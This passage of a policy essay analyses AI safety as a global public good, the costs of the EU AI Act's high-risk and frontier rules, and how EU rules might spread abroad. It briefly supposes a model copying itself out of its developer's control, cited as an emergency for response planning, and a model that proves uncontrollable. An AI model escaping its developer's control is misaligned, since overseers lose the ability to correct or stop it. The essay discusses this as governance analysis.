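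Discovering a safety method doesn't ensure that anyone uses it. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and better methods won't be enough unless developers have stronger incentives to adopt them. The EU can publish a safety test on its own, but someone has to make developers run it and act on the result.

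Sharing research can also spread dangerous abilities. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, a March 2025 paper by Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues from Oxford, the Carnegie Endowment and other institutions, calls this the "safety-capability paradox". For example, a better understanding of how a model works internally may help people supervise it, but may also help them build a more powerful and riskier one.

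They list work that governments can separate from advances in capability, including tools that detect harmful content, testing protocols, shutdown mechanisms and procedures for handling incidents. Other work is harder to separate, including research on making advanced systems pursue the goals people intend, tests that themselves require sophisticated AI reasoning, and improvements in reliability. The boundary is blurry even in their own account, because they use interpretability (the study of a model's inner workings) as an example of the paradox but later list interpretability tools among the work that can be separated.

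A developer jurisdiction may keep its best safety work secret for fear of helping a rival, leaving the rest of the world with only the best published work. Blomquist and colleagues suggest that countries with advanced AI but no such rivalry could act as "safety entrepreneurs", though the most advanced countries are competing with each other. The EU has less of a lead to protect, so it risks less by publishing, but it also has fewer frontier laboratories to do the work.

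### Incident reports, standards and model weights

Incident reporting mostly follows the sum rule, because each report adds to what regulators know. The EU can collect many reports on its own, since the AI Act's reporting duty also binds foreign providers. Other countries can free-ride only if the EU publishes or shares those reports.

Reports are easier to combine if everyone describes incidents in the same way. Mengesha points to nuclear safety, where the International Atomic Energy Agency provides a standard classification of incidents, and to public health, where international rules require countries to issue alerts within set times. AI incident reporting is harder to standardise because incidents cross the usual categories. For instance, a cyberattack might disable a biology laboratory's safety controls.

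Knowing about incidents is of limited use without plans for responding to them. Mengesha argues that companies and governments underinvest in such plans because the benefits are spread widely while the costs fall on whoever has to slow development or keep spare capacity. Mengesha proposes a registry in which AI companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and public agencies state in advance what they would do in specific emergencies, such as a model copying itself out of its developer's control. A public authority would check the plans for gaps and conflicts.

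Mengesha thinks one country could start such a registry, and that partial coordination helps those who join because they learn what to expect from each other. That seems right for hospitals and power companies in Europe, which could prepare together even if nobody abroad took part. But some of the most important plans would have to come from American laboratories. The registry is also only a proposal, and Mengesha warns that organisations might file impressive plans they could not carry out.

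Common standards are partly a coordination problem. If regulators in Brussels, Tokyo and Brasília accept the same test report, a developer has to prepare it only once. One jurisdiction can write the standard alone, and it benefits when others copy it for free. Agreeing on how strict the standard should be is harder, because a country may attract business by asking for less. Blomquist and colleagues class developing safety standards as an aggregate effort that needs broad participation, partly to stop developers from moving to places with easier rules.

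The security of model weights follows the weakest-link rule. If laboratories in three countries hold equally capable models, a thief needs to steal only one, so the worst-protected laboratory determines how easy the theft is. The EU can require good security from companies that sell there, but this achieves little if an equally capable model sits on a poorly protected server elsewhere. Free riding is less tempting here than in most of AI governance, because a laboratory that saves money on security risks losing its own most valuable asset. The rule applies only among models of similar ability, since a thief who steals an older model does not get the capabilities of a newer one.

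### Restraint by every dangerous developer

Restraint is the hardest task to classify. Suppose three developers in three countries each have a separate 1% chance of causing a catastrophe through carelessness. The total risk is about 3%. A country that stops its own developer cuts that total by about one percentage point, whatever the others do, so efforts add up.

Suppose instead that a certain kind of model has a 3% chance of being uncontrollable no matter who builds it, and that all three developers intend to build it. Stopping one or two of them leaves the risk at 3%, and only stopping all three removes it. Someone who mainly fears careless developers should therefore expect more from unilateral regulation than someone who thinks the technology itself is the danger, because a jurisdiction acting alone can at most delay a danger that comes from the technology.

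A country that keeps developing AI while others hold back may also gain a commercial or military lead, which makes restraint harder than in the Vienna weakest-link game. There, a participant who knew the target had nothing to gain by falling short when everyone else met it. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes the AI case as a free-rider problem in which countries benefit from restrictions elsewhere but prefer to keep their own advantages. They may also sign an agreement and continue development in secret.

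AI Impacts saw some hope in the taboo on nuclear weapons, which no country has used in war since 1945, even when using them would have brought a military advantage. However, a developer could secretly train a model it had promised not to train, whereas everyone would notice a nuclear attack.

A country can restrain only the developers within its power. The United States and China could each supply a large share of the total restraint, but whichever holds back risks giving the other a lead in a race. The EU has few frontier developers to restrain, so its main contribution is to refuse access to its market to those who take dangerous risks. Countries with no frontier developers benefit from everyone else's restraint but cannot contribute any.

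### Who owes what

It is therefore odd to call Brazil a free rider in the same sense as a country that races ahead while others hold back. Blomquist and colleagues worry that calling AI safety a global public good could obscure this difference. If safety is everyone's responsibility, the companies and governments with the most power over it may feel less responsible. Most of the risk may come from a few countries, while the harm could fall anywhere. Poorer countries also fear that safety requirements will slow their access to AI. Climate negotiators faced a similar complaint and adopted the principle of "common but differentiated responsibilities", under which all countries have duties but not the same ones.

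Whether Europe's burden is unfair depends partly on who created the danger. A Brazilian who is safer because of European tests pays nothing for them, but he did not create the danger that made them necessary. It seems fairer to charge the developer that profits from the model, much as a factory should pay to clean up its own pollution. When the AI Act makes an American company pay for tests, it places part of the burden on the party that arguably should bear it. The EU has a stronger complaint against a government that hosts the developer and leaves Europeans to supervise it than against people who merely benefit from the tests.

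### Whether AI safety is one good

Because the tasks differ so much, one could object that "AI safety" is a loose name for many things rather than a public good. Anomaly made a similar criticism of Barrett, who had counted the protection of human rights as a global public good because people sympathise with victims abroad. Anomaly replied that, by that logic, hiding a massacre might serve as well as preventing it. He urged economists to separate outcomes people actually want from those a moral theory says they should want. Nearly every government wants to avoid an engineered epidemic, so preventing one is a clear case of a shared good. Restricting the political opinions a chatbot may express is not, because governments disagree about which ones to allow.

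Some parts of AI safety are also excludable, as when a company patents a safety technique or a regulator refuses to share test results. Blomquist and colleagues accept that safety tools can be excludable, but not that the outcome of averting a disaster can be.

The objection is a good reason to distrust any single estimate of how much free riding there is in "AI safety". It also suggests that the EU could gain leverage by reserving confidential incident reports for governments that share their own. That might work for reports about fraud or faulty medical software. But it would make little sense to withhold a warning about a model that helps people design pathogens, since an epidemic that began abroad could reach Europe.

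## What regulating advanced AI costs the EU

The worked example assumed, for illustration, that EU rules cost Europeans €30 billion over ten years. In practice, companies spend money on compliance and taxpayers fund supervision. Rules can also put off investors and start-ups, and make European firms and hospitals slower to use AI. The costs of compliance and supervision are fairly easy to estimate. Lost investment and slower adoption could cost far more, but the evidence on them is much weaker.

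Most published estimates cover the AI Act's rules for high-risk uses, such as software that marks exams or screens job applicants. Those rules affect many ordinary European businesses, while the rules for models with systemic risk affect roughly a dozen developers, so these figures are a poor basis for estimating the cost of testing frontier models.

### Estimates for high-risk uses

The compliance cost estimates people still quote date from 2021, when the Commission was preparing its proposal. In *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence*, Renda, Arroyo and colleagues (2021) estimated the cost of compliance for an AI product that costs €170,000 to develop. They listed the tasks each planned requirement would create, estimated the hours with a cost model from Germany's statistical office, and discussed the results with experts and companies.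 They estimated that compliance would cost €29,277 per product, about 17% of the development cost. The largest item was making the product robust and accurate (€10,733), followed by human oversight (€7,764).

Companies already do some of this work and get faster with practice, so Renda and colleagues expected the cost to be about 36% lower by 2025. They estimated a total of €1.6 billion to €3.3 billion for that year, assuming that 10% of AI products would count as high-risk. Their summary describes this as the cost to the global AI industry, but the UK government's *Evidence to support the analysis of impacts for artificial intelligence governance* treats the study as covering only the EU.

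An outside examination for certification would add €16,800 to €23,000 per product. A company that chose to certify through a quality management system (documented procedures for building and checking its products) would pay €193,000 to €330,000 to set one up and €71,400 a year to maintain it, though it could spread most of this over several products. The study left out fees for outside lawyers and consultants.

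The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, used the study to reach a much higher estimate. Mueller's *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years* put the cost to European businesses at €10.9 billion a year by 2025 and predicted that AI investment would fall by almost 20%. The study's team disputed this in CEPS's *Clarifying the costs for the EU’s AI Act* (2021), arguing that Mueller had probably multiplied the 17% by all AI investment. But the main requirements apply only to high-risk systems, and the full 17% applies only to a company that currently meets none of them.

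If 10% of AI investment goes to high-risk systems, the five-year cost falls from €31 billion to €3.1 billion. Subtracting 36% of that for existing practice and learning leaves about €2 billion.

Mueller defended his figure in ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021), saying it included the cost of quality management systems. Commission staff replied that most companies making AI systems already have one. He also said, correctly, that the debate depends on how much AI counts as high-risk. His report classed more than a third of the economy's non-financial sectors, by value, as high-risk. However, the Act covers particular applications. In education, to use CEPS's example, it covers systems that assess students or decide who gets in, but not everything a school might use. Even if 35% of AI investment were high-risk, the €31 billion would fall to about €11 billion.

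The critics' case is stronger for small companies. Mueller warned that a small business could pay up to €400,000 for one high-risk product and lose about 40% of its profits. Voss (2022), a member of the European Parliament, repeated the claim, assuming a turnover of €10 million and a profit margin of 10%. The €400,000 is the first-year cost for a company with no quality management system. In later years, maintenance would cost about 7% of its profits. That is still a serious expense for a start-up, and CEPS accepts that such costs matter for small firms.

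Nobody can check these forecasts against actual spending yet, because the high-risk rules don't apply until December 2027. The industry association DIGITALEUROPE has since estimated that complying with the Act costs €3.3 billion a year, according to The Parliament Magazine's *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators*. That equals the top of the 2021 range, so it may be the same estimate rather than new evidence. The association estimates that EU cybersecurity rules cost €60.2 billion a year, about 18 times as much.

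### What compliance costs a frontier developer

There are far fewer estimates for frontier models. One of the most detailed is The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023), which estimated the cost of complying with a European Parliament draft, the strictest on these models of those then under discussion. For each model, it assumed a developer would need technical documentation, a quality management system, five additional staff for at least three months at San Francisco salaries, and two rounds of outside evaluation in case the model failed the first. The table compares this cost with the total investment needed to build the model, including chips, other hardware, a year's wages and energy.

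| Training compute (floating-point operations) | Total investment | Compliance cost | Compliance as a share of investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | €61 million | €0.8 million | 1.34% |
| 10^25 | €234 million | €1.0 million | 0.42% |
| 2.1 × 10^25 (GPT-4) | €457 million | €1.0 million | 0.22% |
| 10^26 | €2.0 billion | €1.4 million | 0.07% |

The share falls because a model that takes a hundred times as much computing power to train doesn't take a hundred times as long to test.

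These percentages make compliance look cheaper than it is, because they count the full price of chips that a developer can reuse for its next model. It is fairer to compare compliance with the cost of the training run alone. If a run at the 10^25 threshold costs €50 million, in line with the estimate the Commission cites, compliance adds about 2%, which is still small.

The Future Society wanted stricter rules, and its estimate leaves out some duties in the final Act, including incident reporting, copyright policy and protecting the model against theft. Security could be expensive, although a developer has its own reasons to pay for much of it. Even if the estimate is far too low, compliance would still cost little compared with the investment in the model. If a developer needed 50 people all year for compliance, each on the highest salary The Future Society used, about €425,000, it would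 pay €21 million. That is 15 times the estimate for the largest model but about 1% of the investment in that model.

A developer could lose more from a delayed launch than it spends on compliance staff. If a new model would earn €100 million a month in Europe, launching a month late could cost the developer up to €100 million in sales. The loss would be smaller because some customers would keep paying for the older model. The Act doesn't require the Commission's approval before launch, so any delay depends mostly on how long the developer takes to finish its tests and how cautious its lawyers are.

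Even so, complying directly with the frontier rules seems cheap for the industry as a whole. If 12 developers each released three models a year and paid €1.4 million per model, they would spend about €50 million a year in total. Over ten years, that would come to about €500 million, a sixtieth of the €30 billion in the worked example, and Europeans would pay only part of it.

### Supervision

Supervision is cheap too. In May 2024 the Commission said that the AI Office would have more than 140 staff (Law Society of Ireland, *EU’s AI office to employ more than 140*, 2024). Two years later, Virkkunen told a member of the European Parliament that it employed more than 140, over 40 of them in the safety unit (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). If each official costs €150,000 a year, 140 of them cost €21 million, or about 5 cents a year for each person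 in the EU. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* puts the office's funding at €46.5 million, compared with the £100 million Britain initially gave its AI safety institute.

The office is growing slowly. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* counts 71 people in the two units that handle compliance and advanced models, with about 40 more posts expected in 2027. AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* reported in July 2026 an expansion of 38 people. That matches a Commission plan to fill 53 posts, 15 of them from within, but the plan also covered new work, including supervising AI systems inside large online platforms.

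Skilled people seem harder to find than money. The safety unit had no permanent head from mid-2024 to the end of 2025 (tportal's *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama*), and few independent evaluators are qualified to assess frontier models (Lawfare). Meanwhile, the office sent formal requests to more than 30 companies about one issue alone, missing summaries of their training data (Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*).

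Too little supervision may be worse for Europeans than too much. Developers will spend money on tests and reports whether or not the AI Office has the expertise to check them, but the reports improve safety less if nobody can tell which ones are wrong. Doubling the Office's €21 million payroll would be a small expense for more reliable tests.

### Who pays

American critics argue that the burden falls mainly on the United States. Nagrath (2026) points out in *The EU AI Act's Costs to American Innovation* that, of 12 developers whose models have probably crossed the systemic-risk threshold, seven are American and one is European. American chatbots receive more than 95% of European chatbot traffic, and American companies also supply many high-risk systems, such as Palantir's police software. Nagrath concludes that American companies will bear a disproportionate share of the cost, leaving them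 less to spend on competing with China.

American companies will probably do most of the compliance work, but it is less clear that their share is disproportionate, because a company with most of the European market also collects most of the European revenue. Chinese developers pay less mainly because they sell less in Europe, where they have 0.03% of chatbot traffic, so paying less is probably not an advantage for them.

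Nagrath also relies heavily on the size of possible fines. She compares Microsoft's annual revenue of $281.7 billion with the $13 billion a year it projected from AI, and notes that fines run up to 7% of worldwide turnover. For Microsoft, that would be nearly $20 billion, more than its projected AI revenue. But that maximum applies only to violations of the Act's prohibitions. Under the 3% limit for general-purpose models, Microsoft could be fined up to about $8.5 billion.

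That is still an enormous fine, but it is not a compliance cost, because a company pays it only if it breaks the rules and the Commission chooses the harshest penalty. If the chance of such a fine were 1 in 1,000, the expected cost would be $8.5 million. Fear of fines can also cost law-abiding companies money, because unclear rules lead them to buy more legal advice or hold back a product that would have been legal. The Commission can reduce this cost with clearer guidance.

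European customers bear the cost of compliance if a company raises its prices, while its mostly American shareholders bear it if the company accepts lower profits. How much the company passes on to customers depends partly on the type of cost. Testing a model costs the same whether a thousand or 100 million Europeans use it, so the developer has little reason to charge each customer more. Even if it passed on the full €1.4 million for a model with 100 million European users, each would pay less than 2 cents. Costs that rise with each European customer, such as checking how they use the product, are more likely to raise European prices. According to the UK government's evidence, the 2021 study did not account for companies passing costs on to customers.

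The Center for Data Innovation is part of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), Nagrath's publisher, as Tech Monitor points out. In 2021 the center said that the Act would cost the European economy €31 billion, while in 2026 ITIF stressed the cost to American companies. Europeans and Americans can both lose, and the two complaints concern partly different rules. But an American shareholder and a European customer cannot both bear the same euro of compliance cost. To the extent that Nagrath is right about who pays, acting alone costs Europeans less, but the American government has a reason to object.

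### Lost investment and the example of the GDPR

Estimates made before a law takes effect tend to include paperwork but leave out how businesses respond. Voss complains that the Commission calculated what companies would save from having one set of rules under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, but not what they would spend to comply. The GDPR has applied since May 2018, long enough for economists to study its effects.

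Jia, Jin and Wagman (2018), in *The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment*, compared venture deals in the EU and the United States before and after GDPR took effect. Relative to the United States, the number of EU deals fell by 17.6% and the amount raised in an average deal fell by 39.6%. These declines measure the law's effect if deals in both places would otherwise have followed the same trend.

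Those are large falls, but they cover only the first months, when investors knew least about how regulators would apply the law. Some may have delayed investing rather than withdrawn for good. The comparison also exaggerates Europe's loss if investors moved money to American start-ups, because each dollar that moved lowered the European total and raised the American one.

Janssen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, studied 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. They found that the GDPR led about a third of available apps to leave and that the number of new apps fell by half in the following quarters. Developers can't tell in advance which apps will succeed, so fewer attempts mean fewer successful apps as well as fewer failures. Using a model of how people choose apps and how developers decide to enter the market, Janssen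 and colleagues estimated that the law reduced the benefit to consumers by about a third in the long run.

This estimate does not subtract the value of better privacy from the cost, and some of the apps that left may have been those the law was meant to discourage. The law's effect is also hard to separate from the effects of other changes in the store, since European users could download apps from developers all over the world and no large group of apps was clearly unaffected.

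The GDPR is a closer precedent for the high-risk rules than for the frontier rules. It covers almost any business that handles personal data, including a two-person team with a free app and no lawyer. For a team that small, compliance costs of a few thousand euros can make the app not worth keeping. A company that has raised €234 million to build a model at the 10^25 FLOP threshold is unlikely to give up because compliance costs €1 million. The threshold also exempts nearly all start-ups from the strictest duties.

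Start-ups could still suffer indirectly if they build products on frontier models that arrive late in Europe or not at all. Because Europe has few potential frontier developers, losing even one would matter. The GDPR studies are a good reason to take seriously the risk that fewer companies will enter the market, but their percentages don't apply to a market with a dozen large companies.

### Whether regulation is what holds Europe back

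Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, gave the case against EU regulation much of its political force. In *The Future of European Competitiveness* (2024), a report for the Commission, he argued that overlapping and inconsistent digital rules make it harder for European companies to grow. He has also said that the GDPR raised the cost of data for EU businesses by 20% relative to American ones, and has called for suspending the AI Act's high-risk rules (Silicon Continent's *Why is the AI Act so hard to kill?*).

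But Draghi also blamed scarce risk capital, electricity prices two to three times those in the United States, and a single market still divided by national rules. These factors matter more for frontier AI than the Act's compliance costs.

Martens (2024) reports in *Catch-up with the US or prosper below the tech frontier* that investors put more than $35 billion into AI start-ups worldwide in the first half of 2024. The EU attracted 6% of this, or about $2.1 billion, which is roughly what The Future Society thought a single developer would need for one model at 10^26 FLOP. The EU does better at AI patents and at training researchers, but Martens notes that the results tend to flow to the United States.

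This happened before any of the Act's rules for models applied. Investors may have anticipated them, since the Commission proposed the Act in 2021, and the GDPR was already in force. But an expected compliance cost of around €1 million per model seems unlikely to explain much of a gap of tens of billions.

Energy is a small part of the cost of training an advanced model. The Future Society estimated the energy cost at €8.7 million for a model trained with 10^26 floating-point operations. If European electricity prices doubled that cost, the increase would be about six times the estimated cost of compliance, but small compared with the €1.9 billion cost of chips and other hardware. Electricity matters more once millions of people use the model every day.

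Fragmentation is harder to separate from regulation, because it often consists of differences between national rules. A start-up that wants customers in Germany, Italy and Poland has to deal with different tax systems, employment laws and public buyers. A single AI Act should help, since it replaces what could have been 27 national laws, but it also overlaps with other EU legislation. *Simplifying European AI Regulation* (2025) therefore recommends clearer and more sector-specific rules instead of deregulation.

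Draghi's argument is stronger against the whole body of EU digital law than against the frontier rules. COCIR's *Joint industry statement on the AI Omnibus* cites his estimate that Europe needs an additional €750 billion to €800 billion of investment a year. DIGITALEUROPE's figure for the cost of the AI Act is less than half a percent of that. Repealing the frontier rules would save only a small fraction of the Act's cost, and a European rival to OpenAI would still need chips, money and customers.

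### Slower adoption

The largest cost could come from Europeans using AI later or less than they otherwise would. A hospital might postpone buying software that reads scans because it isn't sure what the Act requires. That delay would add nothing to compliance costs, but patients would wait longer for a diagnosis. The EU's economy produces about €18 trillion a year, so a 0.1% reduction in output from slower adoption would cost €18 billion a year, more than five times DIGITALEUROPE's estimate for compliance.

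Nobody has shown whether the Act has an effect of this size. Mueller's prediction that AI investment would fall by almost 20% rests on the same cost figures that CEPS disputed. American models are widely available in Europe, and Nagrath cites a finding that more than 76% of German companies using AI rely on them. Looser rules might still increase these companies' use of AI, or they might reduce it by weakening trust. A hospital, for example, may be more willing to buy software that someone has had to test. The 2021 study did not estimate this effect on trust.

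The frontier rules should slow adoption less than the high-risk rules, because they place duties on developers and not on users such as hospitals. The exception is when a developer withholds a model from Europe, since users there can lose far more than the developer would have spent on paperwork.

### What the Omnibus postponed

The EU has already shown reluctance to bear some of the costs of regulating AI. In November 2025, the European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) proposed amendments to delay most of the high-risk rules. It allowed the rules for uses such as recruitment and education to move from August 2026 to as late as 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, from August 2027 to as late as 2 August 2028. Forkast gives the same dates for the version adopted in 2026.

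The Commission's main reason for the delay was that member states were late in appointing authorities and the technical standards explaining how to comply did not exist yet. Enforcing the rules anyway would have made compliance more expensive, since each company would have had to guess what the rules required. Industry groups wanted the Omnibus to go further, and COCIR complained in a statement that manufacturers already covered by product-safety laws faced two or three layers of rules.

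The Commission estimated that the AI amendments would save €297 million to €433 million, less than €1 per person in the EU. A larger figure of €5 billion by 2029, reported by CIO Dive, covers the whole package of digital reforms, including changes to data and cybersecurity law. Both figures are for administrative savings and don't subtract losses to the public, such as those of a qualified applicant whom biased recruitment software rejects during the additional 16 months.

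The delay did not apply to the frontier rules, which the EU began enforcing on schedule (Wilson Sonsini, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026). The Omnibus proposal also gave the AI Office more work and more staff. Based on the free-rider problem alone, we would expect the opposite, because the high-risk rules mainly protect Europeans while much of the benefit of the frontier rules goes abroad.

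Missing standards explain part of the difference, since the frontier rules had a code of practice ready in time. Another likely reason is that the high-risk rules impose costs on thousands of European manufacturers, banks and software companies, which can complain to their own governments, while the frontier rules mostly impose costs on a few foreign developers. European governments may therefore be willing to make the rest of the world safer as long as their own companies bear little of the cost. Their support for the frontier rules could weaken if Europe developed more frontier companies, or if the United States found a way to make Europeans pay.

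## How EU rules reach users elsewhere through companies

The EU's rules for frontier models protect people in Brazil or Japan only if developers also change what they sell there. The AI Act doesn't require this. It sets conditions for models sold in Europe and leaves an American company free to offer a different version everywhere else. If the company applies the European rules in Brazil anyway, that is a de facto Brussels Effect. (Brazil's government might also copy the Act into its own law, which is a separate route.)

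This effect is different from the Act's legal reach, though the two are easy to confuse. Greenleaf notes in *EU AI Act* that people use the term loosely, and separates four meanings, including EU law that directly binds companies abroad. A Californian developer that tests its model in order to sell it in Paris is obeying a law that applies to it. The de facto effect starts when customers in São Paulo also get the tested model.

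### Bradford's five conditions

Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, named the effect in a 2012 article and wrote a book about it in 2020. Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, build on her account, in which EU rules spread through companies under five conditions:

1. The EU market is so large that leaving it would cost a company more than complying.
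2. The EU has the expertise to write workable rules and the power to punish companies that break them.
3. EU rules are stricter than those elsewhere, at least in some respect. Otherwise companies would have nothing to change.
4. The rules apply to something that cannot easily leave. European consumers stay in Europe when a product gets more expensive, whereas investors can move their money.
5. Splitting the product by region is costly, so companies prefer to sell one version everywhere.

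A company changes its product for Europeans because of the first four conditions, and it makes the same change for everyone else because of the fifth.

Siegmann and Anderljung add that the industry's companies must sell in several regions. EU chemical rules spread widely because chemical companies sell all over the world. The metal industry is mostly regional, so almost no companies carried EU metal rules abroad.

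The best-known digital example is the GDPR. According to a 2019 thesis that Siegmann and Anderljung cite, 58% of popular websites gave American users both the GDPR's right to have their data deleted and its right to take their data to another service. The other sites offered at most one, so even the GDPR spread only partly.

### One version or two

Siegmann and Anderljung turned the fifth condition into a comparison of profits. A company that has decided to stay in Europe has already paid to develop a compliant product, so that cost no longer affects its choice. In simplified form, it will sell the European version everywhere if

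cost of keeping two versions > revenue lost elsewhere + extra running costs elsewhere

The lost revenue is how much more customers outside the EU would have paid for a version without the European changes. It can be negative if those customers trust the European version more.

Suppose EU rules require a developer to stop its model from helping with cyberattacks. Selling an unrestricted model outside the EU would bring in €20 million more and save the €5 million it costs to run the restriction there, a total gain of €25 million. If a separate version requires a second training run at €50 million, the developer will sell the restricted model everywhere. If a €1 million filter switched on only for EU accounts achieves the same result, the developer will keep two versions.

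Whether a company also applies an EU rule elsewhere depends on how early in production the EU and non-EU versions have to separate, which Siegmann and Anderljung call early or late "forking". Tesla reduced Autopilot's capabilities in Europe with a software update and left its cars elsewhere unchanged. A company can also add a notice that a customer is talking to a chatbot without changing the underlying model. But if a rule requires different training data, the company may have to train a second model from the start.

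Running costs also affect whether a company applies an EU rule worldwide. Facebook had an estimated 15,000 to 35,000 people reviewing posts in 2021, and a service with twice as many users needs roughly twice as many reviewers, so extending a European moderation rule to the whole world would be expensive. Testing a model has no running cost that grows with the number of users.

Their predictions date from August 2022 and concern the Commission's 2021 draft, which had no rules specifically for general-purpose models. They tentatively expected the high-risk rules to spread outside the EU for medical devices and perhaps for software that manages workers. They expected less spread for credit scoring and government services, because those markets are regional. For general-purpose models, they thought the rules were likely to spread in some cases, depending partly on whether the final law covered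 such models and whether compliance required changes in training. The final Act covers them, and some of its duties require changes in training while others don't.

They also thought EU rules could spread through contracts. A company that builds recruitment software on someone else's model may need the developer's help to comply, and may pay for it. But the developer can instead forbid such uses, as OpenAI did when it barred customers from using GPT-3 to help decide who gets credit, jobs or housing.

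Other writers expected less, and Brookings' *The EU AI Act will have global impact* predicted a limited effect overall, mainly in regulated products and international online platforms. However, it predicted more confidently than Siegmann and Anderljung that one rule would lead most websites and apps worldwide to tell users when they are talking to an AI. Siegmann and Anderljung thought this depended on whether customers came to see the notice as a sign of honesty, because a company can easily show it only to people with European internet addresses.

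Crum (2025), in *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, doubts that the GDPR is a good precedent, because privacy law dealt with a familiar problem while the risks of AI are still uncertain, and because the AI market may not become as concentrated as much of the internet did. The point about concentration is weaker for frontier models, which few companies build. Crum's argument that the AI Act mostly prescribes procedures seems stronger. A duty to assess and reduce risks leaves each company to decide much of what that involves, so two developers could follow the same procedure worldwide and give their users quite different levels of safety.

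### How much leverage the EU has over frontier developers

Before ChatGPT was released, Siegmann and Anderljung estimated the EU's share of the world AI market at 15% to 22%. The low figure is the EU's share of world GDP, and the high figure is its share of software sales. An estimate based on AI spending falls between them.

Figures from Anthropic, a leading developer, are more recent but less specific. The United States accounted for nearly two-thirds of its $4.6 billion in sales in 2025, according to Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026). The EU's share must therefore be smaller than the remaining third or so, which also includes countries such as Britain and Japan. But Anthropic said that nearly 80% of consumer use of its Claude models came from outside the United States, according to Reuters' *Anthropic to triple overseas workforce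 as AI demand soars beyond US* (2025). Subscriptions, however, brought in only $789 million of its 2025 sales, far less than customers who pay by usage.

The European market may be growing more important to AI companies. CNA's *AI startup Anthropic expands in Europe with offices in Paris, Munich* reports that Anthropic called Europe, the Middle East and Africa its fastest-growing region, with annualised revenue more than nine times that of a year earlier.

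The EU market is large enough to make a developer comply in Europe, but rules that noticeably worsen the product are unlikely to spread to users elsewhere. Suppose the EU accounted for 15% of Anthropic's 2025 sales, or about $690 million. Giving that up to save a few million in compliance costs would make no sense. But if a rule made the model worse and cut the other 85% of sales by 5%, Anthropic would lose about $195 million a year. Training a second model for Europe would then be cheaper, even at €50 million.

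The EU can also impose large fines, but the AI Office is short of expertise. EU rules are stricter than American federal law, although they add less where California or New York requires the same thing. European users won't move abroad to get a model, but the developer can withhold it from them. Euronews (2026) reports a study that found 11% of advanced releases reached Europe late or not at all, which it attributes to data protection rules.

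### Which duties should spread

Developers usually collect data, train a model, shape its behaviour with further training and test it for the whole world at once, so EU duties that affect this shared model should also reach users elsewhere. When developers sell access through apps and online services, they can vary by region the filters that check requests and answers, the labels users see and the features they switch on. Duties they can meet with these regional settings may change the service only in Europe.

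| Duty | What the developer does | Who is likely to benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Test for dangerous abilities | Tests the shared model | Everyone, if the developer then fixes the model itself |
| Protect the model against theft | Secures the places that hold its weights | Everyone |
| Respect EU copyright law | Leaves some works out of the training data | Owners of those works, wherever people use the model |
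| Summarise the training data | Publishes a document | Anyone who reads it |
| Keep documentation and report incidents | Sends information to the AI Office | Mainly Europeans, unless the office shares it |
| Tell users they are talking to an AI | Adds a notice | Mainly Europeans, unless customers elsewhere want it |
| Mark AI-generated images and sound | Adds a machine-readable mark | Probably everyone |
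| Obey the Act's bans | Removes a feature | Mainly Europeans |

The notice and the mark could spread differently, even though both are cheap to add. A developer knows roughly where a user is but not where the user's image will end up. Siegmann and Anderljung point out that the draft Act could apply to a system outside the EU if people used its output in the EU, so marking every image may be easier than guessing which ones will reach Europe.

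Tests are more likely to spread beyond the EU than fixes. If a test shows that a model can help someone design a pathogen, the developer knows about the danger and can remove it for everyone by retraining the model. It could instead filter the model only for European accounts. The AI Office would have good reason to reject that filter, since a user in another country could still start an epidemic that reached Europe.

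The office would have less reason to object if the harm affected only the user. A filter that stops European accounts from getting dangerous medical advice protects Europeans whether or not Brazilians have it. So the benefits of EU rules are most likely to spread outside the EU when the harm could cross borders.

### Who signed the Code of Practice

Developers might apply some rules in the voluntary Code of Practice worldwide, because its safety and security chapter covers the most capable models rather than particular uses. Most of the leading American developers have signed at least that chapter, but Meta and the major Chinese developers have not signed any of the code. Kroet (2025) counted about 26 early signatories in August 2025, and the European Commission's list had 21 in September 2026. A company may withdraw its signature at any time, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*.

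Signing the EU code of practice makes it easier to do business in Europe. The European Commission promised signatories less paperwork and said it would focus its enforcement on whether they follow the code. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that signatories could also expect smaller fines, and that the American government accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign. A company would therefore have good reasons to sign even if it didn't intend to change anything in Brazil.

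The big developers' own safety frameworks give better grounds for expecting the same treatment everywhere. These are published policies on which dangers a company tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* base their precautions on what a model can do, not on where its customers live. In principle, a Brazilian user of the same model therefore benefits from the same tests. But a company's commitments to the EU give Brazil's government no right to enforce these policies, and the companies can rewrite them. Filters and features can also differ by region under a worldwide policy.

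### What companies' documents show

The most widely reported evidence of a Brussels Effect comes from the Thomson Reuters Foundation, which analysed information on 2,973 companies worldwide. Hajdari reports in *How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules* that 13% of them had a formal framework for governing AI. Of those, 53% mentioned the AI Act, and 47% of the companies that mentioned it were headquartered outside the EU.

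About 390 companies had a framework, and about 205 of them cited the Act. The 47% reported in headlines is the share of those 205 that were outside the EU, or about 96 companies. These were roughly 3% of the companies in the analysis, and about a third of them were American. The foundation says the effect "is not yet broad-based" and is strongest where companies have a market incentive to follow the rules.

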